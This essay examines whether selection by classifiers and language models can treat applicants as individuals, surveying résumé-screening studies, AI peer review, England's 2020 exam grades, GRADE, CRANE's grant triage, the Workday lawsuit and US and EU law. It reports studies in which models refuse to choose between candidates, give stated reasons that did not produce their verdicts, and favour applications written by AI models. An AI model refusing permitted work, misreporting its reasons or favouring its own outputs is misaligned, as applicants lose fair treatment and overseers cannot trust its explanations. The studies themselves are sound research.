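Ana's letter helps her only if the model reads it well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design. From 186 job descriptions, they generated résumés that exactly met the requirements, then added or removed up to three qualifications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, chose the better candidate in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs that differed by one qualification and in 98 or 99 per cent of those that differed by three. Most of these two models' errors were refusals to choose. Results were similar under three wordings of the instructions. On real résumés from an online forum, however, accuracy fell by an average of about nine percentage points across all the models tested.

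Newer models still make some odd mistakes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports a similar test, run in November 2026 on four models that anyone can download, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé of a candidate for a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered the candidate's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. When asked to check the requirements one by one, the models detected a missing one 26 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The cut-off score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a college that changed models and kept its cut-off would be applying a different standard without knowing it.

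The order of candidates also affects which one a model chooses. Roy and colleagues found that all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a small advantage for the first candidate in a list of four, using different models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference. A college can avoid order effects by scoring applicants one at a time, or by shuffling the list repeatedly and averaging the results.

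Vohra and Ravikiran mainly looked for differences between groups. They made 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, changing only the names to suggest different races and sexes. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They note that names are a weak signal of race, and that they can rule out only effects above a certain size.

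Finding no difference between groups doesn't mean that each person gets the right score. Roy and colleagues also found no overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. But one model gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Such cases are poor evidence of caste discrimination, because the researchers picked them out after seeing the results, and in some of them the surname associated with a disadvantaged caste scored higher. The cases do show that two people with the same qualifications can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off even when their groups' average scores are similar.

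Essays have no correct score, so researchers compare a model's scores with people's. Isley and colleagues had a model grade essays on seven qualities, including grammar and commitment to public service, and weighted the grades to fit the ratings of five admissions officers. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings. That is fairly close, but the weights were chosen to match those ratings, and neither the score nor the ratings measure how well applicants later did.

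Purdue University has used such scoring to select applicants for a summer research programme. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models scored about 1,200 statements of purpose and that a coordinator reviewed the results in about four hours, compared with weeks in earlier years. If the coordinator looked at every statement, each got about 12 seconds on average. The models disagreed most about the statements with low scores, so the choice of model mattered most for the applicants who looked weakest.

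### AI reviews of academic articles

Reviewing a scholarly article is a harder test of open-ended judgement, because a useful review has to address the particulars of a new argument. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers. The comparison used 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and a second model, GPT-5.5, judged which review of each paper was better.

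In November 2026, *AI Article Review 'Better Than Humans at Their Best'* (Jones 2026) reported that the AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time. The editors' rankings are more persuasive, since an AI judge may favour AI-written prose, but the sample is small. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87 per cent would be 26 out of 30 rankings. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones.

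This is hard to explain if software can deal only with typical cases. But reviewing papers is still quite different from selecting people. The reviewers were advising authors on how to improve a draft, and Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. A reviewer can also find a paper's faults by reading it, but reading Ana's letter can't settle whether she will finish the course.

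### Does the model still judge Ana by other people?

A defender of individual justice can reply that language models make the problem worse, because the classifier judged Ana using data about 50 strangers, while a language model draws on text written by millions. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) raise a related objection to judges using language models to find the ordinary meaning of a law. They argue that this replaces the court's own determination with other people's aggregated judgements, including their biases.

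The reply is right that the model's habits come from other people's texts, but the model uses those texts differently from the way the classifier used other people's records. To disregard Ana's "yes" about leaving a course, the model must have learned that bankrupt companies stop teaching, which is a generalisation about companies, not about applicants like her. It does generalise about people when it estimates whether someone with day shifts and no dependants will finish, but a tutor making the same estimate would also generalise about people.

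Kidder and colleagues think that a difference remains, because the tutor can empathise. By their definition, the tutor does this by sharing some of Ana's feelings and imagining the situation from her perspective, while remaining aware of being someone else. They argue that the method matters as well as the result. A lender who approved loans at random might happen to approve someone with exceptional circumstances, but it wouldn't have respected her claim, because her circumstances played no part in the decision. That example is a stronger objection to lotteries than to language models, because if Ana's score falls when the college deletes the bankruptcy from her letter, the bankruptcy did play a part in the score.

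On this account, the model can't offer a person's effort to see things from Ana's side. Kidder and colleagues leave open whether applicants are owed that effort or whether it is only a way of collecting evidence. Human selectors do better only when they make the effort, and a tutor with 600 files may not. The effort also has its own bias. Kidder and colleagues say that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, which should work best on applicants who resemble the tutor. A tutor who has never worked nights has to fill in what that is like from what other people have told her.

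### Did the stated reasons produce the score?

The note that came with Ana's 70 may be inaccurate, even though it appears to explain how the college weighed her circumstances, which a classifier could never do. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. Castleman and colleagues found unsound explanations when models cited "better formatting" to justify choosing between equal candidates whose formatting was much the same.

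Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affected models' verdicts but were missing from their written reasoning. They compared verdicts on pairs of applications that differed in one respect and checked whether the reasoning cited that difference as a reason. In hiring and admissions, several of the seven models accepted women, or applicants with names or details associated with minorities, about 3 to 6 percentage points more often, usually without citing sex or race. In one pair of loan applications, changing a sentence about religion changed the verdict. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

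Those models date from 2025, so the effects may not be the same size in current ones. But the problem with reasons remains, since Roy and colleagues report that their newer models' decisions and justifications often diverged. Explanations can also differ between applicants who get the same decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model rejects two equally qualified people. One learns which experience to gain, while the other learns only that she doesn't meet the requirements, so only the first has been given anything to dispute.

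The remedy is to test a model's stated reason instead of trusting it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this by finding cases where a model rejected an option for lacking some fact, adding the fact, and asking again. The results were mixed and came from small models choosing between encyclopedia entries, but the method suits Ana's college. The college could remove the bankruptcy from her letter and have the model score it again several times. If the average stayed at 70, the bankruptcy described in the note would have made no difference to her score.

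Nobody can test a tutor this way, because she will remember the first version of the letter, and there is little reason to think that her account of her own reasoning is more reliable than a model's. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied forbade applicants to use AI but had no system for detecting it. Its admissions officers nevertheless gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written with AI, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Detection software disagreed with about a third of those suspicions. An applicant who had written her own essay could therefore lose marks for suspected cheating without being told or having a chance to respond.

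Adding a human reader may not help much either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from a simulated model that favoured some races. They followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

### The same reader at every college

If most colleges use one of a few language models, they will keep judging Ana's applications in the same ways. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and the rankings of any two models had an average correlation of 0.91 or 0.92. The researchers had chosen half of the candidates as clearly better matches for the job, which makes agreement easy. Models agreed much less on grant proposals in *Can Large Language Models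 Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), where their scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with those of human reviewers.

People agree even less than that in some settings. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an average agreement of 0.242 between individual reviewers and 0.381 between panel members. Inconsistency is a large part of why human selectors predict worse than formulas, but it also means that an applicant whom one tutor misjudges has a fresh chance with the next.

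Models seem to share a bias toward certain kinds of AI writing. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates. On a ten-point scale, the scoring models put letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the average and letters by a small model that runs free on a laptop 0.53 points below it. The gaps shrank when the scoring models also had the candidate's CV. In the worst combination, where stronger candidates used the free model and weaker ones used a better tool, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the tool. About as many lost their places just from the addition of letters when everyone used the same tool.

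Models may treat people who write their own applications more harshly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) started from 2,245 human-written résumés. According to Pagan and colleagues' summary, the models preferred their own versions 67 to 82 per cent of the time, and candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted.

Human readers have the opposite preference. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants to the master's programme sent at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written. Isley and colleagues estimate that in the two previous years, using AI lowered a typical user's chance of admission by about 3.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to applicants from poor families, adds in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that colleges' rules conflict, because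 some encourage AI help while a widely used application form treats AI-generated content as fraud. Ana may lose points with a model if she writes her own letter, or with a tutor if she has it polished, in both cases for reasons unrelated to her aunt or the bankruptcy.

### What is left of the incompatibility argument

The ban on generalising from other people applies to language models as much as to classifiers and tutors. The objection to fixed inputs used to separate tutors from software, but in principle it no longer does, because software can now also take in a consideration nobody had planned for. When Binns wrote that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the strongest support for that claim was that a person could do this. Anyone who still defends the claim has to appeal to empathy, or to having a person who answers for the decision, and both are different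 arguments from the one about classifiers.

The objection still applies to any selector that the college does not allow to consider further information. This includes the original classifier, a language model that fills in 216 columns, and a tutor with a scoring sheet. It also includes a model that could have asked Ana about her aunt but had instructions only to score the form.

A language model that can take in an applicant's explanation may still give it the wrong weight, and there is little evidence on how well models do this. The résumé experiments vary qualifications, names and the order of candidates, but none includes an unforeseen circumstance that ought to change the decision. A researcher could add a good excuse to some files and an equally moving but irrelevant story to others, then check whether only the excuse raised the score. The same files could go to tutors, who might also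 be swayed by the irrelevant story.

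## Institutions that selected by formula, and the law

The college that refused Ana is invented, but real institutions have used formulas and software to grade or select people. Some dropped the method after protests, and at least one company is defending its software in court. These cases are easier to compare if we ask what each procedure left out about the individual.

### England's exam grades in 2020

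In March 2020 the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Universities still needed grades for A-levels, the subject exams that pupils sit at 18, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without exams.

For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, and they would have put about 38 per cent of entries at A or above, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. For larger classes, Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced their grades with calculated ones.

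Its model first worked out what share of a school's pupils should get each grade. With the terms rearranged, the formula was

P = C + r × (q − p).

P is the share of this year's pupils who get a particular grade, and C is the share of the school's pupils who got it in the same subject over the previous three years. The other terms correct for this year's pupils being stronger or weaker than the earlier ones. p is the share of the earlier pupils who could have expected the grade given their exam results at 16, and q is the same share for this year's pupils. r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose results at 16 were on record.

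The table applies this to an invented class of 20 pupils, all with results on record, so that r is 1.

| Grade | Past results (C) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this year's pupils (q) | This year's share (P) | Grades available | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 7 | 8 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 35% | 35% | 7 | 6 |
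| D | 25% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 4 | 2 |

The exam boards then gave out the grades in rank order. (They also made adjustments to get the national totals right, which the example ignores.) Leah is third in the class and her teachers gave her an A, but there are only two As, so she gets a B. Seven of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers gave them.

Suppose Leah also had the best results in the class at 16. Those results helped to raise q, and so helped the class get its second A, which went to another pupil. If the same 20 pupils had attended a school where 20 per cent of past pupils got an A, and the correction had been the same, the class would have had five As and Leah would have got one. Everything she had written in two years of study counted only through its effect on her teachers' ranking.

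Ofqual published the results on 13 August. In England, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, nearly all by a single grade, and 2.2 per cent were higher. Pupils protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, and pupils received their teachers' grade unless the calculated one was higher.

Some of the anger was about unequal treatment of schools. Teachers' grades stood when a school had only about five pupils in a subject, because it had too few past results to rely on, and they kept some influence in classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Ofqual had checked the results for bias, including by sex, ethnicity and poverty, and reported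 no sign that its model had introduced any. Even perfect checks of this kind couldn't have detected the problem Leah complained about, because a school's past results can lower a pupil's grade whatever group she belongs to.

Leah's complaint is also stronger than Ana's in one respect. People read an exam grade as a record of what a pupil has achieved, but nobody outside Leah's school looked at the essays she had written. She could say that the grade on her certificate was not about her work at all, whereas Ana was asking for a prediction that took account of more facts.

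The reversal made the grades more individual but not obviously fairer. A teacher's grade was at least a judgement about Leah, though teachers also generalise from earlier pupils. But some schools had graded strictly and others optimistically, so pupils at strict schools were now at a disadvantage in competing for university places. Ofqual's formula had suppressed this difference between schools, which was the main argument for using a formula.

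### A doctoral programme that learned from its own committee

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to help choose doctoral students. The department received far more applications than its committee could read closely. GRADE's developers trained it on the committee's earlier decisions, so its score for a new applicant was an estimate of how likely the committee was to admit her.

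That makes GRADE different from the classifier that scored Ana, which was at least based on a record of who had finished the course. GRADE's training data included no such outcome, so the program would have been rated perfectly accurate if it had reproduced all the committee's decisions, including the mistakes. If the committee had tended to pass over people from little-known universities, the program would have learned to mark them down, and its agreement with the committee would have counted as evidence that it worked.

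The inputs included grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's previous universities and words from her letters of recommendation. "Best", "award" and "research" in a letter raised the score, while "good", "class" and "programming" lowered it. Students lost points if an impressed referee wrote only "good", although the penalty is understandable because impressed referees rarely stop at that word. The program treated the letter as a collection of words, so a sentence explaining a poor year would have affected the score only through the individual words in it.

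At least one person looked at each file, so GRADE did not decide alone. The committee spent most of its time on applicants near the borderline, and the developers estimated that this cut review time by at least 74 per cent. The saving came from reading some applicants' files less carefully than others, which is the unequal distribution of individual justice that worried Binns. An applicant with a very low score got a quick check from a reader who already knew GRADE's prediction.

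The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying the system had become too difficult to maintain. Critics had also objected that a program trained on past admissions decisions would repeat any unfairness in them.

### Grant proposals that no person read

In 2026 CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), invited bids for small projects. It had about £580,000 for grants, enough for eleven of the largest awards. An AI tool rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

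Applicants had had some warning. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) said that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The panel could keep its half of that promise by ranking whatever the software had left. It is harder to see who was accountable for the review of a proposal that had no human reviewer. (One of the topics on which the network wanted research was how to "maintain meaningful human control" when people work with AI.)

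Applicants could write proposals of up to 4,000 words in any format they liked. A good language model might have taken account of everything they wrote. If so, the procedure still lacked a person who had read the proposal and could answer for rejecting it. Whether this matters depends partly on how well the software interpreted the proposals.

The evidence on that point is not encouraging, though it comes from small, freely available models and not from the tool CRANE used. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* compared six of them with the reviewers of 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. If a funder used such a model to reject the lower half of its proposals, it would lose about 41 of every 100 that reviewers would have put in the upper half, compared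 with 50 if it tossed a coin, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. The paper suggests that models might help to identify the weakest proposals for early rejection, which is much more cautious than rejecting half of them.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, and their judgments do not settle which research deserves money. A rejected applicant might have done no better with a person. But CRANE soon stopped defending the method, and in early October it committed to redoing the review and reassessing all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

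### What applicants allege about Workday

Workday is a California company whose software employers use to manage job applications. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, accuses the company of unlawfully screening out people who applied for jobs at other companies. The suit is the first proposed class action to challenge AI screening software so broadly, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

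In the latest substantial ruling, on 22 June 2026, the federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims the plaintiffs had recently added. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What Workday replies | What the court has decided |
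|---|---|---|---|
| Does California law apply? | Workday broke it from its headquarters there | Not to people elsewhere applying for jobs elsewhere | It can apply |
| Disability | The software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment | It considers only job qualifications | The claim can go ahead |
| Age | The software disadvantages people over 40 | Most of those who joined can't show that it scored them | A preliminary order in 2025 let people join; Workday wants it reversed |
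| Race and sex | It disadvantages Black applicants and women | The claims are false | Nothing yet on whether they are true |
| Asian American applicants | It disadvantages them too | The claims are false | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs added the claim in the wrong way |

The next dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. In filings on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed class actions that could cover millions of applicants and asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

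Workday argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to set them up, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Both points are serious, but an applicant who receives an automatic refusal or no reply usually can't tell whether software scored her, so she can't show that it scored her unfairly.

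We therefore still don't know what the software left out about any particular applicant. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with the job posting, which could miss the reason for a gap as easily as Ana's form did. But the disability claim would help only some of the people with gaps. If an applicant's gap came from illness, a system that counted it against her might be using it as a stand-in for disability. A gap from a year of unemployment after her factory closed would be just as misleading about her work, but she would have no disability claim.

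### AI in college admissions

American colleges have begun to use similar tools. Fortune (2025) reported that Virginia Tech was introducing an AI essay reader and expected to send out decisions a month earlier. A person and the software each score an essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The official in charge of enrolment praised the software for never getting tired or having a bad day. Such consistency is a good reason to use the software, given how much recruiters' marks vary with the time of day, but it doesn't show whether the software took account of what was unusual about an applicant.

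In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, for information about the use of AI in admissions and in choosing scholarship recipients. Its letter refers to reports of colleges using chatbots to review essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the committee noted some applicants and parents are worried about this. The inquiry may show how common the practice is, but it gives applicants no new rights, so those who object today have to rely on older law.

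### True averages about women

The American case closest to Ana's complaint is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department took larger pension contributions from its female employees than from its male ones, because women on average live longer and so draw their pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the average, but the Supreme Court struck the policy down. It held that federal employment law does not allow an employer to treat people "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class".

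Although a defender of the ban on generalising could have written that sentence, the employer could comply with the ruling without learning anything new about any woman. The Court removed sex from the calculation and left the rest of it to averages. Suppose women draw a pension for 20 years on average and men for 16, and the workforce is half women. After the ruling, everyone pays for 18 years, including a woman or man who will die a year after retiring.

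Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, explains another way in which the law's demand for individual treatment is narrow. Every selection procedure sorts people into groups. A university may turn away everyone who did not complete high school, and no court will ask whether a particular applicant was an exception. American law probably would not stop even an employer who rejected people from St Louis out of irrational dislike. It forbids inference only from a short list of characteristics, such as race, religion and sex. Shin argues that this list makes sense only because of unjust inequality between the groups those characteristics define, so a right that courts describe as protecting "persons, not groups" depends on a concern for groups.

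Binns extends the objection from the rejected woman to Ana, but American courts have not, because leaving a course early is not a legally protected characteristic.

For members of the groups it protects, the law can go further than any measure of group fairness. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), minority employees had failed a written exam required for promotion. Their employer argued that minorities as a group had lost nothing, because it had promoted minority candidates from the eligibility list at a higher rate than white ones. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, as Shin recounts, the statute mainly protects the individual employee. Similarly, a college that adjusted its cut-offs until the totals for women and men matched could not assume that it had met its obligations to each woman. But the employees in *Teal* could bring their case only because they alleged that the exam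 excluded a disproportionate number of minority candidates, so a white colleague who failed it because of a migraine would have had no such case.

### Points, whole files and race

The Supreme Court has twice discussed admissions by formula and by reading whole files in language that sounds like a ruling on individual justice. In 2003 the University of Michigan's undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150 and normally admitted those with at least 100 points. Applicants from under-represented minorities received 20 points automatically. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* the Court ruled the automatic award unconstitutional because it gave applicants no individualised consideration. Chief Justice Rehnquist observed that an applicant whose artistic talent rivalled Picasso's would have received at most five points for it. The university argued that it had too many applications to consider each one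 individually, but the Court rejected this defence.

On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the admissions policy of the university's law school, which read each file as a whole (a practice called holistic review) and treated race as one consideration among many.

The Court's ruling on Michigan's formula is a strong precedent for the objection to fixed inputs, but it applied only to race. The formula also gave ten automatic points to state residents and four to the children of graduates, which put a talented painter from Ohio whose parents had studied elsewhere at a disadvantage. Had the college removed only the 20 points for race, the Court would have had no reason to intervene, and the painter's talent would still have earned five points.

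In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, although both used holistic review. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that universities must treat a student "based on his or her experiences as an individual". An applicant may still write about how race has affected her life, and a university may give her credit for qualities such as the courage she showed in the face of discrimination.

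Both sides in that case claimed to be defending the individual. In the majority's view, a racial preference treats the applicant who gains from it as a representative of a group. Justice Jackson, dissenting, imagined two applicants to the University of North Carolina whose families had both lived in the state since the university was founded. The white applicant would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate there, while the Black applicant would be the first, because the university once excluded people like his ancestors. She thought a college that had to disregard race could not properly consider their stories. Eidelson's account partly supports each side, because it can fault a selector either for relying on race or for ignoring it.

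Neither opinion requires a university to read applicants' files. The right to individual treatment limits what a selector may do with race. A college that admitted students purely by test score would comply with the ruling. Ana's college would also comply, as far as race is concerned, if its classifier neither used race nor relied on a stand-in for it.

### Automated decisions in European law

European law instead regulates how decisions are made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based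 on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" offers an easy way out. In 2020, when Britain still applied the GDPR, Ofqual maintained that its model made no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part in the process. Teachers had indeed ranked Leah third. No person had decided that third place should mean a B. (Britain has since relaxed its own version of Article 22, in the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025.)

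In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells scores to colleges could fall under Article 22 even if a tutor signs every refusal, provided the tutors nearly always follow the scores. The Court left national courts to decide how often the tutors would have to depart from them.

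A second judgment, from February 2025, concerns explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data about her would have changed the result. If the firm says that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

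Such an explanation could be very useful to Ana because she would know which fact to dispute. The college might have to tell her that her answer about leaving a course had lowered her score, and that she would have been admitted if she had answered "no".

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for those who build and use such systems. Most AI systems that select students, assess learning, filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk under the Act. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Colleges and employers must keep the system's logs, tell applicants that they are using it and appoint competent people who can overrule it. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can also ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

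Most of these duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the Parliament and the Council of member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring and education. A few prohibitions took effect earlier. Since February 2025 the Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, which rules out scoring an applicant by whether she looked enthusiastic on camera.

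### Should there be a right to a human decision?

Article 22 reflects the idea, which many people find obvious, that a human should make important decisions about people. American courts have moved slightly in the same direction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, said that a risk score could not determine Eric Loomis's sentence. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues that there is no good general case for such a right, at least against the state.

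Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision. People might decide more accurately than machines. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and in being given reasons. The machine's decision might itself be defective, because it is badly reasoned or insufficiently individual. Or the use of machines might harm society more widely. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, and that the better remedy is usually a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

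He also doubts that the two kinds of decision are as distinct as the right implies. People choose the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, so they are always involved at some point, and the real disagreement is about when. GRADE supports his view, because its scores summarized hundreds of human decisions, all made before the applicant applied.

Huq gives one example in which a program did better than people and another in which a person caught an automated system's mistake. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city let people choose instead, and they found far fewer. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

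Taylor needed somebody to check the facts. A right to a human decision would not have guaranteed that, since a careless official could have read the same report and refused her again. A teacher's grade would not necessarily have been more accurate than Ofqual's either. Huq is persuasive on these points, but the right he proposes instead also has a gap. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as accuracy. But a decision could meet all those standards and still fail to take the bankruptcy into account. Ana's score of 0.30 was accurate for people who gave the same answers, and the college reached it without breaching confidentiality or using a protected characteristic, so her objection to fixed inputs would still stand.

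### What Ana could claim

Suppose first that Ana applied to a public college in Ohio. The college did not reject her because of her race, sex or religion, so the court decisions that protected the women in Los Angeles don't help her. The Constitution requires a public body to have some rational basis for treating people differently, but Shin calls this constraint "weak at best", and a college that prefers students who have not left courses early would easily satisfy it. Ana might have a claim if she had left her course because of a disability, but she left because the training company went bankrupt, so she very probably has none.

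She would do better in Vienna. If the classifier had decided alone, or if the staff had nearly always followed it, she could ask how it had used her answers, explain what happened in March 2024 and insist that a person consider her objection. The GDPR also lets people add a statement to misleadingly incomplete records, so she could require the college to record why she left, although the classifier could not use that explanation.

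The reviewer would not have to change the result. The regulation requires the college to give Ana a hearing but does not specify how much weight her explanation deserves. It also does not address the use of the 50 strangers' outcomes. After hearing her, the reviewer could decide that the bankruptcy was not her fault, change that answer to "no", run the classifier again, and admit or refuse her based on what had happened to a different set of past trainees. On the strict reading of individual justice, the college would still not have made a decision about Ana herself.

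## The case for reconsidering machine learning in selection

A college can hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. Binns ended his 2020 paper with a suggestion for institutions that want to. If they really care about treating people as individuals, and if machine learning is incompatible with individual justice, perhaps they should reconsider using it for such decisions at all. Set out in steps, the practical argument is:

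1. Individual justice matters in this selection.
2. A classifier cannot supply it.
3. The selector must therefore supply it in some other way, justify doing without it, or stop using the classifier.

Elsewhere in the paper, Binns discusses a different problem, which is that anyone who applies a fairness measure has to make disputed assumptions about society, such as how much of a gap in test scores comes from discrimination. He says decision-makers who face this problem may find rejecting machine learning altogether to be "the only viable option".

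The argument doesn't by itself favour giving up the classifier. Replacing it with a tutor who also generalises wouldn't resolve a complaint about generalising. If the complaint is about fixed inputs, the college can keep the classifier and add somebody who listens to applicants. The choice depends on how well the classifier works, what would replace it, and how much a hearing would cost.

### Whether the college may use the system at all

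In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss whether an institution is justified in using such a system at all. They think this question comes before questions of fairness between groups. If a government uses face recognition to oppress people, making the software equally accurate for every race does not justify using it.

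The chapter argues that a classifier should be compared with the whole arrangement it would replace. People often defend classifiers by pointing out that human minds are hard to inspect too, but colleges and employers seldom leave an important decision to one mind. They have written rules, several people with different roles, and ways to challenge a result, partly because individuals are biased and inconsistent. A college that installs software and drops the telephone call and the appeal removes these safeguards along with the fallible tutor.

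For decisions that matter to people's lives, the chapter expects an institution to do at least three things:

- explain how the outcome it predicts relates to goals that everyone affected can accept
- show that the system is accurate in actual use
- give people a way to challenge or change the result.

Ana's college would struggle with all of them. It predicts who will finish, but it may also want to train people who have few other chances. It can check the accuracy of its predictions only for the applicants it admits, and it gave Ana no way to respond.

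The chapter also weakens a common excuse for ignoring information, that it costs too much to collect. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen accept this excuse, but applicants will often supply the information for free. Ana would gladly have written a sentence about the bankruptcy. In one real case, an assessor was using software to decide whether someone qualified for a state-funded carer. In the field for foot problems, the assessor recorded that there were none, because the person was an amputee. The assessor already knew about the amputation, but the form had no place to record it.

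### Seven objections to selecting by prediction

Narayanan and Barocas go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, written with Angelina Wang and Sayash Kapoor. The four reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight systems for close study, and raised seven objections to each. The table pairs their examples with what each objection could mean for the college.

| Objection | Example | At Ana's college |
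|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them more likely to | It refuses people who would finish if it paid their bus fare |
| The recorded outcome is not what matters | A health programme used patients' costs to stand for their needs | Finishing may say little about learning |
| The records describe other people or conditions | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its records | Earlier trainees had different tutors |
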